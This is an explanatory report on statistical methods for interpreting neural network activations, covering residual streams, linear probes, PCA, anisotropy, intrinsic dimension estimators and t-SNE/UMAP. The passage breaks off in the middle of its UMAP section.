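# Statistical methods for interpreting the embeddings, attention patterns and latent spaces of neural networks

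## What researchers record inside a neural network

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer does simple arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and training sets the constants in that arithmetic, which are called weights. Researchers can easily record the numbers computed between input and output, but nobody chooses what those numbers represent, so researchers have developed statistical methods to work it out. People use these methods to check what a model has learned, predict what it will do, trace a failure to its cause, and detect changes in a model or its inputs.

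The idea that the numbers inside a network have readable structure predates today's chatbots. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, trace it to work on word vectors from 2013 and to a 2016 experiment on vision models by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. In that experiment, simple classifiers could detect features such as a cat or a dog from a model's inner layers, and they did better on deeper layers.

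In this report, an activation is the set of numbers a network computes at one point inside it for one input. Researchers call an activation a representation when they treat it as a vector that stands for a word or a whole input. An embedding is a vector that stands for a token, a sentence or an image, whether the network looks it up in a table or computes it. A latent space is the space of all the vectors a given layer can produce.

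### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. A tokeniser cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. Common words usually stay whole. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a typical tokeniser splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. The sentence "After the baseball game he put away the bat" has nine words, and we will assume that each is one token.

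Each identifier selects one row of the embedding table. The length of a row is the model's width, d. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, lists widths from 768 for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3; Mistral 7B, a small open model, has 4,096. At this stage the row does not depend on context, so both occurrences of "the" in the sentence get the same row, and "bat" has the same row whether it means the animal or the club.

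The nine vectors then pass through a series of blocks, each with an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads, and within each head every token has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. To update the vector for "bat", a head takes the dot product of the query for "bat" with the key of every token up to and including "bat", and converts the results into attention weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. It uses these weights to average the value vectors, passes the average through a linear map, and adds the result to the vector for "bat". If "baseball" has a large weight, the features of the animal can fade from the vector. In models that generate text, information doesn't pass from later tokens to earlier ones, so nothing about "bat" can reach "baseball". The MLP is a small network that processes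 each token's vector separately.

Both parts add their output to whatever was there before. The running vector for each token is the residual stream, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, writes out as a sum. After twelve blocks,

h₁₂ = h₀ + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + (attention₂ + MLP₂) + … + (attention₁₂ + MLP₁₂),

where h₀ is the row from the embedding table. After the last block the model normalises the vector, which means rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary item. That gives a score for every possible next token, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities.

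| Point in the network | What there is to store | Size for nine tokens, width 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser | one identifier per token | 9 |
| Embedding table | one vector per token, the same in every context | 9 × 4,096 |
| Attention weights | one share per pair of tokens | 9 × 9 for each head in each layer |
| Attention output, MLP output | what each part adds to each token's vector | 9 × 4,096 each, per layer |
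| Residual stream | the running sum after each block | 9 × 4,096 per layer |
| Output | a probability for every possible next token | 9 × 32,000 |

Researchers record these values with hooks, small functions that copy them while the model runs. Libraries such as TransformerLens and NNsight manage the hooks. Some systems, like the one in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026), save the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in each layer, but researchers now usually examine the residual stream, according to *Undercurrent* (2026).

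Recording even a short text can produce a lot of data. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026) recorded the embeddings and the output of all 62 blocks of Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with a width of 5,376. That makes 63 vectors, or about 339,000 numbers, for every token. The study discarded the marker that opens each text, because opening tokens tend to have extreme values and to act as attention sinks, which draw a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. The number of attention weights grows with the square of the text's length. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) describes recording every attention weight in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model with 28 layers of 16 heads. A prompt of 17 tokens produces 448 tables of 17 by 17, or almost 130,000 weights.

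### The activation matrix and the choices behind it

Most statistical methods take a single table as input. For one sentence of T tokens, the residual stream at one layer is a T-by-d matrix with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate, and each row depends only on the tokens up to that point, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains. To compare sentences, researchers reduce each one to a single vector and stack the vectors from n sentences into an n-by-d activation matrix. For 1,000 sentences at width 4,096, this matrix has about four million numbers. Researchers make several decisions when building it, and the results can depend heavily on them, but papers often leave them to an appendix.

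One choice researchers make is which layer to record. There is no agreed best layer, so careful studies record all of them. In *Reading Between the Layers* (2026), researchers trained probes, small models that predict a property from frozen activations, on every layer of a range of models. They then compared 617 layer-by-layer curves to see whether the probes' performance peaked early, in the middle or late.

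Token position can matter even more. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes probes that distinguish short-term from long-term choices in chat prompts. The last token of every prompt is the same line break, added by the chat format, and a probe there reached about 93% accuracy. At the last token of the choice itself, accuracy rose to 99.2%, and the vector separating the two kinds of prompt was more than eleven times as long. Recording only the line break would therefore have understated how strongly the model represents the distinction.

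Instead of picking one token, researchers can combine the vectors of all tokens into one, which is called pooling. According to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the mean dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry because it weights all tokens equally, while the maximum keeps such a signal but exaggerates outliers. In that study of texts about companies' conduct, the last token worked best for environmental content and the maximum for social and governance content. A direction also depends on which tokens researchers used to estimate it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token, then scored every token with them and took the maximum, and performance fell. The paper notes that directions fitted on all tokens might have done better, but it did not test this.

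Recorded vectors also differ in whether they were taken before or after normalisation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that, for two common model families, the widely used HuggingFace library returns the raw residual stream for every layer except the last, which it returns after normalisation. A plot of vector length against depth would therefore show a jump at the end caused by normalisation rather than by the last layer's computation. Other researchers use "residual stream" for vectors recorded after normalisation at every layer, as in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026).

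Some measurements are meaningless at certain recording points. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) illustrates this with queries and keys. Stretching some coordinates of every query in a head and shrinking the same coordinates of every key to match changes the angles between the queries, but every dot product stays the same, and so does the model's output. The angle between two queries therefore depends on how the weights are written, not only on what the model computes. The same change leaves the residual stream untouched, which is one more reason to record there.

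### Room for many directions

Intuitions about space come from two or three dimensions and fail badly in 4,096. The standard measure of how far two vectors point the same way is the cosine: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a short derivation of how large a cosine to expect by chance between two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. If the space is rotated so that one vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other. That vector's squared coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which for 4,096 dimensions is 1/64, or about 0.016.

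So a cosine of 0.1, though small, lies more than six standard deviations from zero. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses three standard deviations as its threshold for a meaningful cosine, which is 0.108 in 768 dimensions. That rule assumes that unrelated vectors are spread evenly in all directions, but real embeddings are not. Luisto measured the cosines between rows of embedding tables and found an average of 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.44 in one version of BERT, an older language model. By the three-deviation rule, nearly every pair of tokens in those tables would count as related.

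A space of d dimensions can hold only d exactly orthogonal vectors, but it can hold many more that are nearly orthogonal, because random directions in high dimensions are almost at right angles. Among 100,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, which form about five billion pairs, the expected number of pairs with a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1 is less than one. Placing the vectors deliberately can reduce the overlap further. Luisto fitted 8,000 vectors into 2,048 dimensions with no cosine beyond 0.0525. A network could therefore give far more than d concepts a direction each, with slight overlaps, which researchers call superposition.

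The width needed to store concepts depends on how many are active at once. If a text activates k concepts and a researcher measures one by taking a dot product with its direction, every other active concept adds an error in proportion to its overlap with that direction. The total error stays below ε if each overlap is below ε/k. Garg and colleagues use this to prove that a width of order k² log m is enough to store m concepts and read each one linearly. For a fixed k, the number of concepts can therefore grow exponentially with the width. They also prove that linear reading cannot work with a much smaller width. If the reading method may be nonlinear, a width of order k log(m/k) is enough, so linear reading requires more width.

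Their work also shows that the direction that represents a concept can differ from the direction that reads it. For example, if a network represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1), the two directions are 45 degrees apart. A probe with weights (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so it reads "cat" perfectly even though it points along neither direction.

### Concepts as directions

Much of this field rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent many concepts as directions in activation space. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) puts it as a formula for the residual stream at one layer,

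h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ,

where b is a constant vector, each v is a nearly orthogonal unit vector for some concept, and each α is the amount of that concept in the current text. If the formula holds, projecting h − b onto v measures the concept, and adding a multiple of v to h changes it. On this picture a mention of the Matterhorn lies far along directions for "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak" at once, to borrow an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025).

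Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the transformer architecture forces linear structure despite its many nonlinear steps, because attention heads and the output layer read the residual stream through linear maps. They trained a small transformer on modular division, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. The model reached about 95% validation accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some runs the linear structure appeared anyway, and in those the probe worked. This is decent evidence that linear readouts encourage linear representations, though it comes from a toy task. Their theorem applies only to features that some linear map reads out, and it is unclear how many of a model's concepts fit that description.

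Yao and colleagues argue that the linear representation hypothesis is several claims, because a constant offset between vectors, a direction that a probe can detect and a term in a sum are different mathematical objects. The claim that each concept corresponds to a single direction has known exceptions. For example, models can arrange the days of the week or the months in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

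### Why a perfect fit proves little

If a concept is a direction, a flat boundary should separate the sentences that have it from those that lack it. The trouble is that in high dimensions a flat boundary can separate almost anything. Thomas Cover worked out how much in 1965, by counting the ways to label N points with two classes so that a plane divides them. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives the argument in a page. Add one point to an existing set. Every labelling that a plane could produce before still works with one label for the new point. If the dividing plane can also pass exactly through the new point, a tiny nudge either way gives it either label, so that labelling counts twice. Repeating the step gives, for planes that need not pass through the origin,

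2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula holds for points in general position, meaning without accidental alignments such as three on a line.

On a sheet of paper, where d is 2, a line can produce all 8 labellings of three points, 14 of the 16 labellings of four, and half of the 64 labellings of six. In general, all labellings are possible up to d + 1 points, and half are possible at 2(d + 1). *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) shows that in high dimensions the share of possible labellings drops steeply around that halfway mark. For a width of 4,096, the two thresholds are 4,097 and 8,194 points. A plane can therefore perfectly separate 1,000 sentences under any labelling, whether the labels mark true and false, mark polite and rude, or are assigned by coin toss.

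Classical statistics was developed for many observations of few quantities, but activation data often contain few observations of many quantities. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that dimension itself is rarely the real obstacle, because structure in the data can still make inference possible. A probe may fit the data because it has found structure or only because it has many adjustable parameters. The basic way to tell is a held-out test, in which researchers fit the probe on one part of the data and score it on another part that played no role in the fitting. A probe that perfectly fits coin-toss labels does no better than guessing on the held-out part.

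The usual score on held-out data is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. If two rude sentences score 0.9 and 0.6 and two polite ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the rude sentence scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A detector that ignores rare cases can still have high accuracy, but it won't have a high AUROC. If one message in a hundred is dangerous, a detector that labels every message safe is 99% accurate and has an AUROC of 0.5.

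An analysis can score well on held-out data for a trivial reason, for instance because rude sentences are shorter than polite ones. Researchers therefore also rerun the analysis on a null model, a system known to lack the effect, such as the same network with random weights. If the same finding appears there, it is not a result of training.

### Present, readable, used

Claims about what a network "knows" conflate three questions: whether a property is present in the activations, whether a given method can extract it, and whether the model uses it.

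In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard text-generating transformers, two different prompts produce, with probability one, different vectors at the last token. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no matches, and their algorithm reconstructed 20-token prompts exactly from the activations of one layer of GPT-2. Any property that the text alone determines is therefore almost always present in the activations, and a failed probe does not show that the information is missing. But the proof also covers networks with random weights. Even an untrained model contains the sentiment of every film review in this sense, so the presence of information is almost no evidence of what a model has learned.

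Reading information from a network's vectors is harder than recording them. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) trained linear probes to identify a sentence's grammatical construction from a single token's vector. Their accuracy was at or near the 25% expected from guessing at layer 1 and passed 90% at layer 2. Layer 2 receives only layer 1's output, so the information must already have been somewhere in the layer-1 matrix. It became decodable at layer 2, meaning that a simple probe could read it from one token's vector.

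A model may not use a property that can be decoded from its activations. The length of the baseball sentence, for example, might be perfectly decodable from the vector for "bat" and have no effect on the next word the model predicts. To test whether the model uses a property, a researcher has to change the activations and run the rest of the model on the altered numbers.

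## Principal components, anisotropy and intrinsic dimension

Researchers often examine the overall shape of an activation matrix before looking for a particular concept in it. They look at the directions in which its rows vary and how many directions are needed to describe them. The standard tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which needs no labels and goes back to Karl Pearson in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in 1933. For a matrix with n rows and d columns, PCA has four steps.

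1. Centre the data by subtracting each column's mean. Call the result X.
2. Form the covariance matrix C = XᵀX / (n − 1). Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries show how pairs of coordinates vary together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, the directions v that C stretches without turning, so that Cv = λv. The eigenvalue λ is the variance of the data along v. Sort the eigenvectors from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.
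4. Project the data by taking the dot product of every centred row with the first k eigenvectors, which leaves k numbers per row.

The first principal component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. A component's share of the variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. Projecting onto the first two components gives a scatter plot whose axes are fixed directions in activation space, unlike the axes of nonlinear maps such as t-SNE and UMAP.

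### Variance and importance

PCA ranks directions by variance, which can differ from their importance to the model. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify two properties of its input, one a simple linear function and the other highly nonlinear, and got both right on held-out data. In the layer just before the output, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. The top components showed neat clusters for the easy property and no clear pattern for the hard one, so a researcher with only that plot might have concluded that the network had never learned the hard property. The gap arose partly because networks tend to learn easy properties first, and it narrowed when training began with the hard one.

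The first principal component can also be irrelevant to the task. In *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), which used image models such as DINOv2 to navigate a maze, this component mostly reflected the background and other distractions.

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, fed text in ten languages to 21 language models. In some layers of BLOOM-7.1B, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, two principal components held 98% of the variance. Probes using only those two components identified the language no better than chance, while probes using the remaining components reached 96–99% accuracy. In those layers, even a cutoff as high as 98% of the variance would have removed nearly all the linearly readable information about the text's language.

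PCA also makes its directions perpendicular, although the features a model represents may overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a benchmark in which PCA did worse than most alternatives at detecting concepts and at steering models. PCA is still a fast and stable way to describe variance.

### The participation ratio

A common summary of the eigenvalues is the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²).

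If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is D. Otherwise it is a soft count of the eigenvalues, in which small ones add little.

The participation ratio, used as a count of dimensions, is very sensitive to the scale of the coordinates. For example, if one of 100 uncorrelated coordinates has variance 100 and the other 99 have variance 1, the eigenvalues add up to 199 and their squares to 10,099, so the ratio is 199² / 10,099, or about 3.9. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation makes every variance 1 and raises the ratio to 100, even though the coordinates carry the same information as before.

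The definition of the participation ratio also varies. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) applies the same formula to singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. For the unstandardised example, this gives 109² / 199, or about 60. Participation ratios from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition and the same scaling.

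Small samples push the ratio down. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that when researchers record every coordinate but only n inputs, roughly

1 / estimate ≈ 1 / n + 1 / true value.

When the true value is 50, a sample of 100 texts gives an estimate of about 33, and a sample of 1,000 gives about 48. These estimates are too low because the usual calculation includes products of an input with itself. Chun and colleagues remove most of this bias by averaging only over distinct inputs.

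### Outlier coordinates and massive activations

Real models have coordinates far more extreme than the one with variance 100. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a handful of values in the residual stream are far larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B the largest is above 2,000, while the median size is about 0.2. These massive activations occur in only two of the model's coordinates, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

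Sun and colleagues then set four of these values to zero in LLaMA2-7B, which ruined its text prediction and cut its average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values instead changed almost nothing. The model depends on these values, but they are nearly the same for every text and so carry very little information about any particular one. They seem to work as constants in the computation, and they help create attention sinks.

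A value that is huge at one token and ordinary at the rest produces very large variance across tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that the affected coordinates spike together in almost fixed ratios, so they lie along a single direction, which PCA finds. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that the first component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. If one component holds 97%, the participation ratio cannot exceed 1 / 0.97², or about 1.06, however the remaining variance is distributed.

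Dropping the first token can stop the first component from dominating, but not in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B it reduced the component's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%.

This probably explains a difference between model families. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) counted the components needed to reach fixed shares of the variance at each layer. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia the count collapsed in the middle layers and recovered near the end, while in Llama it declined gently. The collapse coincided with outlier coordinates, with the largest activations reaching about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. But Li and Subramani recorded only words within sentences, and Llama's massive activations sit mainly on the marker that opens the text, so they would be missing from the data. Probes for grammatical features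 such as tense and number stayed accurate even in the layers where the count collapsed, so those layers still held this information.

### Anisotropy and cosine similarity

PCA begins by removing the mean, but cosine similarity does not, and the mean can be most of the vector. Suppose each text's vector is m + r, where m is the same for all texts and r is specific to the text and averages zero. For two unrelated texts, the specific parts are nearly at right angles to each other and to m. The dot product is then about |m|², and the squared length of each vector is about |m|² + |r|², so

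cosine ≈ |m|² / (|m|² + |r|²).

If the mean vector accounts for half of the embeddings' squared length, unrelated texts have a cosine near 0.5. Subtracting the mean from every vector lowers this cosine to about 0. Researchers call the crowding of vectors into a narrow cone anisotropy, and they usually measure it as the average cosine between random pairs. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) also measures it as the length of the mean vector divided by the average vector length. In the example, this ratio is about 0.71, the square root of 0.5.

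*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) recounts that Mu and Viswanath reported in 2018 that word vectors share a large mean and a few dominant components that reflect word frequency more than meaning. Ethayarajh found in 2019 that anisotropy persists across the layers of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. According to *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026), Timkey and van Schijndel traced much of the problem with cosine similarity to a few "rogue dimensions" in 2021 and proposed standardising the coordinates.

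Standardising can help where centring is not enough. In the earlier example with 100 coordinates, suppose the data are centred and the large coordinate is always either 10 or −10. Two unrelated vectors then have a cosine of about 0.5 if the signs match and −0.5 if they don't. The average cosine is zero, as it should be, but a single coordinate determines nearly every comparison. After standardising, chance cosines are mostly within 0.1 of zero.

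Newer models are still anisotropic. In the study by Holmström and colleagues, random pairs had average cosines from 0.86 to 0.99 at the layers where the models' languages mixed most. *Lost in State Space* (2026) found 0.9999 in the internal states of Mamba-130M, a non-transformer language model. That is an angle of less than one degree, compared with about eight degrees for a cosine of 0.99. But anisotropy varies a lot between models. *Kronecker Embeddings* compared six recent models and found GPT-OSS-120B about 60 times as anisotropic as the next highest.

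A high average cosine does not imply that the variance is concentrated in a few directions. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) discusses this objection to the usual measure. It also uses IsoScore, which is calculated from the eigenvalues and equals 1 when the variance is equal in all directions. Some results from Holmström and colleagues show how much the two properties can differ. The last column is average accuracy in other languages after fine-tuning on English.

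| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Components holding 98% of variance | Transfer to other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 | 0.44 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 | 0.60 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 | 0.55 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 | 0.41 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 | 0.67 |

OPT and Qwen3 have the same average cosine similarity, but OPT spreads its variance over thousands of components and Qwen3 over only two. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 also transfer best between languages, so anisotropy complicates measurement but doesn't obviously harm the model.

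### Intrinsic dimension from nearest neighbours

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within it. When the data are curved, this can be smaller than the number of principal components, because PCA uses only straight directions. For example, some models place the days of the week on a circle, which takes two principal components to describe, though an angle alone locates a point on it.

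The best-known estimator for neural representations is TwoNN, from Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point it uses only the distance r₁ to the nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to the second nearest. Assume that the points lie on a d-dimensional surface and that their density is about constant as far as the second neighbour. The volume of a ball of radius r on this surface grows as rᵈ. Given r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of that radius, so the chance that it lies within r₂/μ of the centre is (1/μ)ᵈ. In other words,

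P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = μ⁻ᵈ.

On a line, half of all points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions only one in 1,024 does. The formula also means that ln(r₂/r₁) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. Averaging it over n points and inverting gives the estimate

d ≈ n / Σ ln(r₂/r₁).

The density cancels out, which is the method's main advantage. Facco and colleagues instead fit a line to the distribution of the ratios, which gives the same answer for large samples, and discard the largest tenth of the ratios to make the fit more stable. With 2,500 points, they estimated a dimension of 13.9 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a sheet rolled up in three dimensions. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ranks TwoNN among the best methods that treat the data as locally flat.

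The estimated dimension depends on scale. When Facco and colleagues added slight noise in 20 directions to points on a plane, moderate samples gave an estimate of 2, and larger samples gave a higher one because neighbours were close enough together for the noise to matter. They therefore recommended looking for a range of sample sizes over which the estimate is stable.

In 2019 Alessio Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to image classifiers and found that the estimated dimension rises in the early layers and then falls. Later studies reported similar patterns in language models, and some researchers have interpreted the rise as a phase in which the model forms abstractions. Chun and colleagues found that the participation ratio also rose towards the middle layers of a Llama 3 model and then fell.

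### Do the estimates follow the true dimension?

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that the rise cannot be a rise in intrinsic dimension. They use the pointwise dimension, the quantity that TwoNN and related methods are meant to estimate. If a ball of radius r around a point contains a share p(r) of the data distribution, the dimension there is the limit of log p(r) / log r as r shrinks to zero. On a surface, for example, halving the radius leaves a quarter of the data in the ball, which gives a dimension of 2.

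The proof relies on network layers being Lipschitz, meaning that they can stretch distances only by a limited factor. Linear layers, convolutions, the usual activation functions, normalisation and residual additions are all Lipschitz. Standard attention is Lipschitz when its inputs are bounded, but not in general.

If a layer stretches distances by at most a factor L, everything within ρ of a point x lands within Lρ of the output f(x). The ball of radius Lρ around f(x) therefore holds at least as much probability as the ball of radius ρ around x. Dividing the logarithms of both probabilities by log(Lρ), which is negative for small ρ, reverses the inequality. As ρ shrinks, the constant log L becomes negligible relative to log ρ, so the dimension at f(x) is at most the dimension at x. Applying this to each layer in turn shows that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next.

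Researchers already knew that the estimators are biased. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points from balls of known dimension and found that TwoNN and a related maximum-likelihood method underestimated the dimension, increasingly so as the true dimension grew. Earlier papers had therefore called their estimates lower bounds and compared only the shapes of the profiles. The proof undermines even those comparisons, because an estimate that rises while the true dimension cannot rise shows the wrong direction of change.

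The proof holds even if the data form several separate surfaces, for instance one for each kind of image, because it applies to each surface separately. When Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension for single classes of images in ResNet-34, an image classifier, the estimates still rose.

A language model has a finite vocabulary, so there are only countably many possible prompts and therefore countably many vectors at any layer. A countable set has dimension zero, yet with 10,000 Wikipedia prompts, the estimates for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B all rose in the early layers. This mismatch arguably counts against the definition as much as the estimators, since a dimension that is zero at every layer of every language model can't distinguish between layers or models.

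### What produces the rise

The estimators use only ratios of distances, so Schulte and Rügamer looked at the distances themselves. In the early layers of the language models, near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts, which pushes the ratios towards 1. If a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 10 and 11, TwoNN's formula gives 1 / ln(1.1), or about 10. Adding 10 to both distances changes the result to 1 / ln(1.05), or about 20.

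They then tested possible causes of this separation. Network width cannot be the cause, because it is 4,096 at every layer of these models. The average cosine between prompts barely changed with depth, staying at about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia. The vectors did grow longer, and their length closely followed the neighbour distances. But doubling every vector doubles every distance and leaves the ratios unchanged, so the arrangement of the points must change as well.

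Their best candidate is the spread of variance over directions, which they measured with the von Neumann entropy. If pᵢ is component i's share of the total variance, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Like the participation ratio, which equals 1 / Σ pᵢ², it is low when a few components dominate and highest when all are equal. Across language models, convolutional networks and vision transformers, the entropy rose and fell with the estimated dimension. Hadfield gives a heuristic argument for this, that TwoNN's estimate for normally distributed points should be close to a participation ratio. The evidence is still only that the curves have similar shapes, since none of these studies changed the spread of variance to test whether the estimate would also change.

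Scale helps reconcile the proof with the published profiles. Suppose points are scattered through a sheet a metre wide and a millimetre thick. The sheet is three-dimensional, but if neighbours are centimetres apart, TwoNN gives about 2. If a layer stretches the thickness a thousandfold, the sheet becomes a cube and TwoNN gives about 3, though the true dimension hasn't changed. On this reading, the profiles measure how many directions matter at the distances between sampled points, and don't show that a layer has added degrees of freedom.

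Schulte and Rügamer propose, as a minimum test for future estimators, that their results should not rise from layer to layer. They also suggest reporting entropy alongside dimension. The test may be too strict for any method based on neighbour distances, because such a method can hardly distinguish the thin sheet from a flat plane when the sample is sparse. This includes newer methods such as L2N2, from *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), which corrects for sample size but still uses ratios of neighbour distances.

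## Two-dimensional maps made with t-SNE and UMAP

A scatter plot of the first two principal components shows little when the variance is spread over many directions. For example, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, used a language model to turn 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia into 768-dimensional vectors. The first two components held 6.6% of the variance, and the plot had no clear structure. Maps made with t-SNE and UMAP, the two most popular alternatives, showed clusters that matched topics such as video games and mathematics.

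t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours, not to reproduce all the distances in the data. The rest of the layout follows from this.

### How t-SNE places the points

*Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced the older method, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding). t-SNE maps n data points x₁ to xₙ in five steps.

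1. Turn distances into affinities. The affinity of point i for point j is p(j|i) = exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−|xᵢ − xₖ|² / 2σᵢ²), where k runs over every point except i. A point's affinities for all the others add up to 1, and most of the total goes to points within a few σᵢ.
2. Choose each σᵢ so that these affinities have a set perplexity, which is 2 to the power of their entropy in bits. Affinities spread equally over 30 points have a perplexity of 30, so it works as a soft count of neighbours. Typical values are 5 to 50.
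3. Combine the two directions: pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.
4. Give every point a position y in the plane, and compute the map's own affinities, qᵢⱼ = (1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²)⁻¹ / Z, where Z is the sum of the same expression over all pairs.
5. Move the points to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ), which is zero when the two sets of affinities match.

The formula for q differs from the one for p because a plane has too little room to preserve all the distances between points in a high-dimensional space. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be equally far from one another, but in a plane only three can. The function exp(−d²) falls to 0.018 at a distance of 2, while 1/(1 + d²) reaches that value only at about 7.3. The second function's slower decline, called a heavy tail, lets a moderate distance in the data become a large distance in the map, which opens gaps between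 groups.

The KL divergence weights each pair of points by its affinity in the data, so it increases much more when close neighbours are placed far apart than when distant points are placed side by side. As a result, t-SNE preserves local structure better than the overall layout.

The points start at random positions, and each pair then acts like a spring, pulling together if the two points are too far apart and pushing apart if they are too close. For the first 50 of 1,000 iterations, van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied every pᵢⱼ by 4, which makes each cluster compact and leaves room for clusters to move past one another. The process can settle in many arrangements, so different starting positions can give different maps.

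### What UMAP changes

*UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) begins with a graph that joins each point to its k nearest neighbours. An edge of length d has the weight exp(−(d − ρ)/σ), where ρ is the distance from the point to its nearest neighbour and σ makes the k weights add up to log₂ k. The edge to the nearest neighbour therefore has a weight of 1, however far away that neighbour is. If an edge has weight a from one end and b from the other, the combined weight is a + b − ab.

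UMAP compares each weight w with a weight v, which falls with distance in the map roughly as 1/(1 + d²). Its loss is a cross-entropy,

Σ [w log(w/v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − v))].

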